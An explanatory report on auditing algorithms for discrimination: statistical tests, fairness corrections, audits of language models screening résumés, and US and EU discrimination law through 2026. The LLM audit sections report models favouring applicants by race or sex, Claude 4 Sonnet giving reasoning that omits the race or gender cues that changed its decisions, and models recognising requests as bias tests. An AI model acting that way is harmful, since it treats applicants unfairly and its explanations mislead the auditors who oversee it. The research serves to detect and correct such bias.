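Bommasani and colleagues used the procedure on data from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants by how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

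| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | After Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Most of the findings of adverse impact against Hispanic applicants disappeared after the correction, but most of those for Black applicants remained. The positions that still showed adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black people. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the overall ratio is the wrong figure, because US guidelines assess each job separately. For example, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate.

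They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. Similarly, an employer auditing one position has no reason to correct for tests of other companies' positions.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

With ten yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Kearns and colleagues avoid testing them one by one by turning the search into a prediction problem. For false positive rates, it works as follows:

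1. Keep only the people without the outcome, and record which of them the model flagged.
2. Train a second model to predict those flags from group attributes alone.
3. Treat the rule it learns, such as "women under 30 born abroad", as a candidate subgroup, and compare the subgroup's false positive rate with the overall rate.
4. Multiply the gap by the subgroup's share of the population, and report the subgroup if the result exceeds a chosen limit.

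The auditor should then measure the gap again on fresh data, because in a search through thousands of subgroups, some will by chance look badly treated.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this kind of audit is as hard as a general learning problem that has no known efficient solution in the worst case. Ordinary machine-learning methods often work in practice, but a search that finds no gap doesn't prove that none exists. Ferrara and colleagues also criticise weighting gaps by subgroup size. A 40-point gap affecting 1% of people scores 0.4, while a 2-point gap affecting 30% scores 0.6, so the audit would rank the smaller gap higher.

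The same search can guide a repair. One algorithm adjusts the model, and another looks for the subgroup now treated worst. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study of models that common fairness methods had already corrected. Many of these models met the criteria for each attribute separately but still had substantial gaps for intersectional subgroups.

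Multicalibration applies a similar idea to scores. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require scores to be calibrated for every subgroup that a chosen class of rules can pick out, including overlapping ones. A simple version of the procedure has three steps:

1. For each subgroup and each band of scores, compare the average score with the observed frequency of the outcome.
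2. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, shift those people's scores by the difference. For example, if women over 60 with scores around 0.30 default 45% of the time, add 0.15 to their scores.
3. Check all the subgroups again, since the shift may have disturbed an overlapping one, and repeat until none exceeds the tolerance.

The procedure must end, because each shift makes the scores more accurate. If the group being shifted makes up a share s of the data and its average error is δ, the shift lowers the mean squared error by s × δ². In the example, if these women are 2% of the data, the reduction is 0.02 × 0.15² = 0.00045. The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of shifts is limited, as long as the procedure ignores groups below a minimum size. This minimum also prevents it from fitting the scores to chance patterns among a dozen people.

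Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to address bias that arises during learning. It does not correct biased training data, so a multicalibrated model of medical costs would still underestimate how ill Black patients are. A multicalibrated model can also have different false positive rates for groups with different base rates.

### What published studies do

Researchers often report a gap without its uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues examined 28 sets of results from studies of fairness in hiring, and 21 of them (75%) gave only point estimates. Only one set gave a confidence interval for every result.

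The medical literature has similar omissions. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 different fairness metrics in 42 papers. Confidence intervals were rare, and few papers addressed sample size or intersections of demographic groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19. None used a fairness metric, although some compared model performance by sex or race.

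Inconsistent definitions also make results hard to combine. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, could not average the gap even across the five studies that defined their measures most clearly, because the definitions were not comparable.

The broadest survey is Putman, Lewis and Rudoler's *How is fairness measured in practice?*, which covers 312 articles published between 2015 and 2025. The articles used 144 different measures, with a median of three per article. Three-quarters justified their choice by citing earlier uses of the measure, and only 5% gave evidence that it suited their case. Two articles involved the algorithm's users in the analysis, and none involved the people it scores.

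## Testing whether a gap reflects discrimination

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that New York City judges released white defendants before trial more often than Black defendants between November 2008 and November 2013, by an average of 6.8 percentage points. The judges may have held Black defendants to a stricter standard. Black defendants may also have been more likely to miss a court date or be arrested again, because of real differences in their circumstances. Or the records may exaggerate the difference in behaviour, if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. Researchers have several tests to distinguish these explanations, but each can give the wrong answer.

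### Regression with controls

The most common approach compares people of different races who are otherwise similar. An analyst regresses the decision on race and a set of controls, such as income and credit score, and treats the remaining effect of race as evidence of discrimination. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call this a benchmark test.

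Leaving out a relevant control can make a regression suggest discrimination where there is none, a problem called omitted-variable bias. If loan officers also looked at savings, and Black applicants had less saved, a regression without savings would attribute some of the refusals to race.

Adding the wrong control can hide discrimination, a problem called included-variable bias. Suppose an employer promotes 60% of workers who have a high-school diploma and 10% of those who don't, whatever their race. Having a diploma is unrelated to job performance, but 80% of white workers have one, compared with 40% of Black workers.

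| Promotion rate | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 60% | 60% |
| Without a diploma | 10% | 10% |
| All workers | 50% | 30% |

A regression that controls for diplomas shows no gap, even though the entire 20-point gap comes from a diploma requirement that gives the employer no useful information.

A control is legitimate if it measures what the decision is supposed to depend on. To test for disparate impact, Arnold and colleagues would compare people with the same potential for the relevant outcome, such as productivity at work or misconduct before trial, and control for nothing else. Criminal history is not a legitimate control in bail cases because it may partly reflect earlier discrimination by police. Among New York defendants with equal potential for misconduct, the release gap was 4.2 points. It shrank to 3.5 when the researchers also controlled for characteristics such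 as criminal history and type of crime.

Some lawyers and economists would test for disparate treatment, which is a different question, by controlling for everything the decision-maker saw. That makes sense for a judge, who may treat two identical files differently, but little sense for a model with no race input, which gives any two people with the same inputs the same score. A regression that controls fully for those inputs must therefore find no racial gap, even if many of them are proxies for race. In Earnest's case, controlling for the default rate at each applicant's college would have removed the effect that the Massachusetts Attorney General objected to.

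### Outcome tests and inframarginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares the results of decisions across groups. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe Black applicants. In police searches, a lower success rate is the sign of possible discrimination. If officers find contraband less often when they search Black drivers than when they search white drivers, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The analyst needs to know how often searches found contraband, but not what the officers saw beforehand. For a predictive model, the outcome test is the same comparison as predictive parity.

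Success rates are an imperfect test for discrimination because they depend on the whole range of risks above the threshold. If police search everyone with at least a 50% chance of carrying contraband, the share of searches that find it depends on how far above 50% those chances are.

| | Risks of the two people searched | Expected hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% and 90% | 75% |
| Group B | 55% and 60% | 57.5% |

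Police apply the same rule to both groups, but the outcome test suggests that they are too quick to search group B. This is the inframarginality problem that also affects error rates. A double standard affects people close to the threshold, but the hit rate averages them with people far above it.

The same problem can conceal discrimination. Suppose the police use a 50% risk threshold for group A and search people with risks of 55% and 65%. For group B they use a 25% threshold and search people with risks of 30% and 90%. Both hit rates are 60%, although the threshold for searching someone in group B is half as high.

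The threshold test tries to infer the thresholds officers use when deciding whether to search a driver. It assumes that an officer estimates the chance that the driver has contraband and searches if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race. The data show how often each police department searched drivers of each race and how often those searches found contraband. The test fits a Bayesian model to estimate the thresholds and distributions of risk that best explain both rates, pooling information across departments.

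*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found evidence of discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers. In Raleigh, the ordinary outcome test had suggested discrimination against white drivers, probably because of inframarginality. Researchers have since used the threshold test on tens of millions of stops across the United States, according to *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017). However, the test can find discrimination where there is none if search policies vary within a department. Gaebler and Goel add that its results are sensitive to the assumed shape of the risk distributions, which the data alone do not determine.

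Their own solution needs only the search rates and hit rates. It indicates discrimination against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If officers applied the same threshold to everyone, the group with higher risks should have a higher search rate and a higher hit rate. A higher search rate with a lower hit rate therefore suggests that officers apply a lower threshold to that group.

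Gaebler and Goel prove this on the assumption that, as risk increases, one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls. They found that this assumption roughly held in data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. In data on 2.8 million stops from 2022, the test found discrimination against Black people at 33 of 56 California police agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. By contrast, the ordinary outcome test suggested that officers at about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

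The combined test can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender approves 50% of applicants in one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% in the other, of whom 67% repay. The second group's lower approval rate and higher repayment rate both suggest discrimination against it, even though the lender applies the same 50% threshold to everyone.

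The test can also be inconclusive. Amsterdam's first welfare model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, but caseworkers also agreed more often with the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The test therefore cannot show whether the city held the two groups to different standards.

### Selective labels and the New York judges

Courts see pretrial misconduct only from people they released, just as lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. This selective labels problem affects both model training and any later test of the model's errors.

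Arnold and colleagues got around this problem by using the large differences in how often judges release defendants. New York assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. If a judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the true rate for all defendants.

No judge releases every defendant, so the researchers extrapolated from the most lenient judges. In an invented example, suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 31%, 34% and 37% among the people they release. Extending the line to a judge who releases 100% gives a rate of 40%. In the real data, which covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges, the estimated misconduct rates if everyone were released were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

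This 9-point difference in risk explains only part of the gap in release rates. The relationship is

total gap = gap at equal misconduct potential + (a × difference in risk)

where a measures how much more often judges release people who would behave than people who would not. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It disappears if the groups have the same risk, or if the judges cannot tell risky defendants from safe ones. The researchers' most conservative estimates put the first term at 4.2 points and the second at 2.6. These figures imply that a is about 29 points, since 0.29 × 9 = 2.6.

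Arnold and colleagues found that 62% of the original gap remained among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This remaining gap was larger among stricter judges. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges act on accurate predictions but disadvantage a group because its average risk is higher. An outcome test would have missed the statistical discrimination, because it detects only bias against people at the margin of release.

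*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses the same method to test a model trained on the charges and criminal records of released defendants, but not their race or gender. With its threshold set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had, the model recommended release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants, by 10.4 percentage points. The gap was 7.9 points between defendants with equal misconduct potential, and by that measure the model discriminated more than the judges did.

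The disparity was concentrated among people who would have missed court or been arrested again. The published estimates imply that the model would have released 65% of such white defendants and 49% of such Black defendants. Among those who would have done neither, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. A validator who checked only for wrongful detention could therefore have missed the disparity. The gap estimated from released defendants alone, without correction, was only 1.2 points smaller, so selective labels had little effect on the estimate in this case.

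Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how to trace such a gap to a model's inputs. For a model that adds up points, the racial gap in scores at equal misconduct potential is

Σ (weight of the input × racial difference in the input at equal misconduct potential)

Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. If a conviction adds 12 points to the risk score, this input contributes 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points to the gap. In New York, nearly all the inputs raised Black defendants' scores in this way. Together they made the average score 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 8%.

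The method requires decision-makers who receive cases at random and differ in leniency. Few lenders or employers meet both conditions in their normal operations, although a lender could approve a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. The method is also vulnerable to bias in arrest data, since heavier policing of Black defendants would make part of the gap in release rates look justified.

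### Changing only the name

A paired test sends a decision-maker two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. In one field experiment with more than 83,000 job applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also use paired advertisements to test how online platforms choose who sees an ad.

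The test is easy to run on a model and gives direct evidence that the signal changes the decision, but it cannot detect discrimination through other characteristics. An employer with a pointless diploma requirement would pass. The hospital model that used cost as a label for illness would also pass, because race was not among its inputs.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are more exposed to this kind of bias because they read the name along with the rest of the résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen of them on 6,006 real American job postings. For each posting, they made four pairs of profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes"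 or "no" when asked whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

This gave 24,024 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.1 percentage points. To test whether chance could explain it, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching decisions:

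(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table gives results for six of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means a gap in favour of white candidates or men.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
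| Gemma-4-31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.4 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates. The largest such gap was 3.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, probably caused by changes in the training developers use to shape models' behaviour. But their panel has only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation.

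### Why the audits disagree

The context of the request can matter as much as the model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers and told the models in every prompt not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When they added a description of Meta from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when they also asked the models to reason before answering, but returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

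Across all their settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates and women. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference. The models' explanations did not help expose the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

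Tests also differ in the form of the model's answer. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that signalled different combinations of gender and ethnic group. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A gap of this size might never change a "yes" to a "no" in a callback test such as Gao and colleagues'.

Keita and colleagues had also changed more than the name, using phrases such as "technical lead" in male versions and "people manager" in female versions. On 300 résumés, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and prompt, but the male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Where these identity cues had a clear effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the total gap.

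Even a name alone is an ambiguous signal of race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for such tests, cites evidence that names associated with race also suggest social class, and that some names signal race more strongly than others. An auditor should therefore use many names for each group, and can add an explicit signal of class to see whether the racial gap changes.

The quality of the résumés can also affect an audit's results. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé had a name, whichever racial group the name suggested. A Claude model rated well-qualified candidates higher when their résumés had names. An audit that used only strong résumés would have missed the Gemini model's lower ratings.

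In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested how much an audit's design affects its result. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in yes-or-no decisions between Black and white candidates was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

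Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings. This can create a false racial gap if an auditor always lists the same group first. When four applications were identical apart from the name, the models always ranked them equal and usually described the request as a fairness or bias test. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby. These ties are weak evidence of how a model would rank real candidates, whose applications differ.

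Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result. Changing the wording of the prompt appeared to bias the models against Black candidates, but the researchers then noticed that they had put Black names and other names on different applications. The applications with Black names had an average baseline rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect disappeared.

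These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the gaps Gao and colleagues found are around a percentage point or less, too small to distinguish from zero without a very large sample. The larger gaps come from particular combinations of model and prompt. An employer should therefore test the exact model, instructions and job description it plans to use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

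### Editing a model's representation of race and gender

As a language model reads, it converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks looked for the part of these numbers that tracks race or gender. They ran models on short invented scenarios about people from different groups, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction, u. They then edited each activation v as the model screened real résumés:

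v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. For example, if texts about Black people average 2 along the direction and texts about white people average 6, the edit sets every text's value along it to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In four openly available models, this edit reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit also reduced a bias towards candidates affiliated with historically Black colleges, whose résumés did not state their race. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college, and deleting names would not prevent that.

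Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. One of them, Gemma 2B, admitted white applicants to university at a rate about 15 percentage points higher than Black applicants with the same range of qualifications. The researchers trained a search procedure to find the part of the model's activations that represented race, then replaced that part with its average across applicants. This cut Gemma's bias by 37% to 57%, but could fail when they changed the prompt format. Both methods require access to a model's activations, which companies selling models through an online interface do not normally give customers.

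Instructions were even less reliable. Gemma's measured bias in hiring more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate. Other instructions reduced the bias to zero, but only because the model then rejected every applicant, so an auditor needs to check the selection rate as well as the gap.

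## Establishing what the law requires and permits

Depending on the country, the type of decision and the group attribute, the law may permit a gap that looks like discrimination in a statistical test, and may prohibit a sensible way of closing it. In the United States, the answer also depends on the date, because several federal agencies changed their positions in 2026.

American plaintiffs can challenge disparate treatment under every major civil rights statute, but they must prove intent. A disparate impact claim requires no such proof, and not every statute allows one. This was the position in December 2026:

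| Decision | Federal statute | Can a plaintiff win without proving intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion, by race, sex, religion or national origin | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes, in the statute's text since 1991 |
| Hiring and employment, for people aged 40 or over | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees, but courts disagree about applicants |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 |
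| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Unsettled; the federal regulator's answer is no |
| Programmes with federal funding, such as most hospitals | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | No |

The last row matters for cases like the hospital model that used cost as a label for illness. Nothing suggests that its designers meant to disadvantage Black patients, so Title VI would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

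### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned an electricity company that required diplomas. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither the diploma nor the intelligence test it accepted instead had a significant relationship to job performance.

A Title VII claim now has three steps, set out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel, 2026). Suppose a résumé model selects 40% of men and 28% of women.

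1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Here, she must trace it to the model and not, for example, to the recruiters who review its choices.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". It might offer evidence that people with higher scores do the job better.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity, known as a less discriminatory alternative. Perhaps the model gives points for an unbroken work history, and removing them would raise women's selection rate to 36% without making the model worse at predicting performance.

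The third step is especially important for predictive models, because developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but have different disparities. If an employer never looked for one with smaller disparities, the applicant's expert may find one.

The four-fifths rule helps with the first step only. Under the rule, the ratio of 0.70 in the example counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, but it isn't part of Title VII. Courts can rely on significance tests instead, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose. The guidelines cover only employment, so the rule has no formal standing in credit or housing.

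### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Regulators then began to change the rules as well.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published its new credit rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no "effects test". Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the Bureau bases this position on differences in statutory wording. The housing and age discrimination statutes prohibit conduct that would "otherwise" deny people housing or harm their employment, whatever the motive, while the credit statute prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which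 the Bureau reads as requiring intent. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

Lenders still break the law if they deliberately use a neutral input as a stand-in for race. But on the Bureau's reading, using an input like the college default rate in Earnest's scorecard violates federal law only if someone chose it for that purpose.

The Justice Department's opinion followed on 9 June. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional, and it proposed a narrower version of each step:

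- Applicants must plausibly link the disparity to a specific practice from the start of the case, and later prove the link.
- Employers need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks qualify by default. So do high-school graduation requirements, although the Supreme Court rejected one in *Griggs*.
- Applicants must prove that an alternative is just as effective, taking cost into account. If experts could reasonably disagree about whether the résumé model needs its points for an unbroken work history, the employer wins.

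The government's main argument is that disparate impact pushes employers into discriminating by race. Its chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored others and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The government therefore wants courts to use disparities only to detect probable intent to discriminate. It also objects to the work of justifying a test. Under the guidelines, an employer that wants to show statistically that its test predicts job performance must meet 34 "essential" documentation requirements.

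Critics reply that intent is the wrong test. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) contends that a screening tool is judged under the law by whether it measures what the job requires, which protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. Burrows warns that AI tools can reject qualified workers for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Kalpana Kotagal made a similar point about biased AI tools when she opposed the EEOC's new enforcement plan, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

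*Ricci* shows that fear of liability can lead an employer to act on race. But a badly chosen label or an unrepresentative sample can harm a group without anyone intending it, so courts would miss much of the bias that models produce if they treated disparities only as evidence of intent.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two actions. One would withdraw the interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other, at an earlier stage, would end the duty to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360 reports that the rescission has since gone to the White House for review. Existing duties remain until final rules take effect, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking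 Initiative* (2026).

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's view that such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account.

### What the agencies cannot change

Only Congress can remove disparate impact from Title VII. The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026), though employers will probably use its arguments in court. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

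Rescinding the guidelines could hurt some employers. National Law Review notes that the guidelines give employers an officially accepted method for proving that a test is job-related. Without them, employers would face the same lawsuits with less certainty about how to defend themselves. Other agencies that apply the guidelines could keep using them.

The courts will decide whether the Bureau's reading of credit law is right. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. According to Husch Blackwell, one federal appeals court has assumed that credit law allows disparate impact claims and another has declined to decide. Mortgage lenders remain liable under the Fair Housing Act, which was also the basis of the US government's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. California, New York and Massachusetts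 allow disparate impact claims under their own laws.

It would be risky for most organisations to stop measuring disparities. The Bureau has indicated that lenders may continue to monitor outcomes by group.

### Lawsuits against software vendors

The main American test case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

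In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim because the plaintiffs had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action*). More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive). Two federal appeals courts have held the same, but the age claim has continued.

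The latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, went mostly against Workday. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California law can apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability to proceed, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

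None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, as Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains in discussing an earlier order.

The next dispute is about causation, the first step of a disparate impact claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November, in which Workday asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. Workday argues that its three disputed features came from two companies, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that the evidence exchanged so far contains no data on age. It also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and almost 500 that did not.

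That last comparison is weak evidence. People who were hired had little reason to join the lawsuit, so the reports cannot show whether the features changed the rejection rate. The missing age data are a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, who need selection rates by age to prove a disparity. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Two applicants tried a different approach in January 2026, when they sued Eightfold, another vendor of hiring software, in California. They argue that its scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants have a right to see them and dispute mistakes. This claim does not require them to prove a disparity because it concerns secrecy, but winning would not make the scores fairer.

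### City and state rules

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish the selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though potential plaintiffs could use that ratio as evidence.

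Few employers appear to publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

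Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

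### The European Union

EU law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation must prove that it did not discriminate. An organisation that could have used a less harmful rule will therefore struggle to show that its own was necessary. In the United States, the plaintiff must prove that such an alternative exists.

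Neutral-looking rules about places can count as ethnic discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but within easy reach elsewhere. In *CHEZ* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that this could be discrimination, even against a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma. A model that penalises certain postcodes could face a similar legal challenge.

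These rules already apply to models. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits will apply from 2 December 2027, after the 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026. Developers will have to examine their data for bias, take steps to reduce it, document the system, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders that use such systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The Act sets no maximum disparity, so developers must still choose how to measure disparity and how much to tolerate.

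### Corrections that use race or sex

If a résumé model selects too few women, the simplest correction is to lower the threshold for women. But a woman and a man with the same score may then get different decisions because of their sex, which is disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress explicitly banned employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

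The Supreme Court has made exceptions for certain voluntary affirmative action plans. National Law Review's *EEOC Moves to Rescind Longstanding Affirmative Action Rule Under Title VII* (2026) explains that the EEOC's July 2026 withdrawal of its own rule on such plans did not overturn those decisions. The Justice Department doubts that they would survive a new challenge. In credit, the Bureau's rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special lending programmes.

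Choosing among neutral models is easier to defend because every applicant faces the same rule. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to discarding the results of an exam that people had already taken. But it accepted that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A developer should therefore compare models before using any of them on real applicants.

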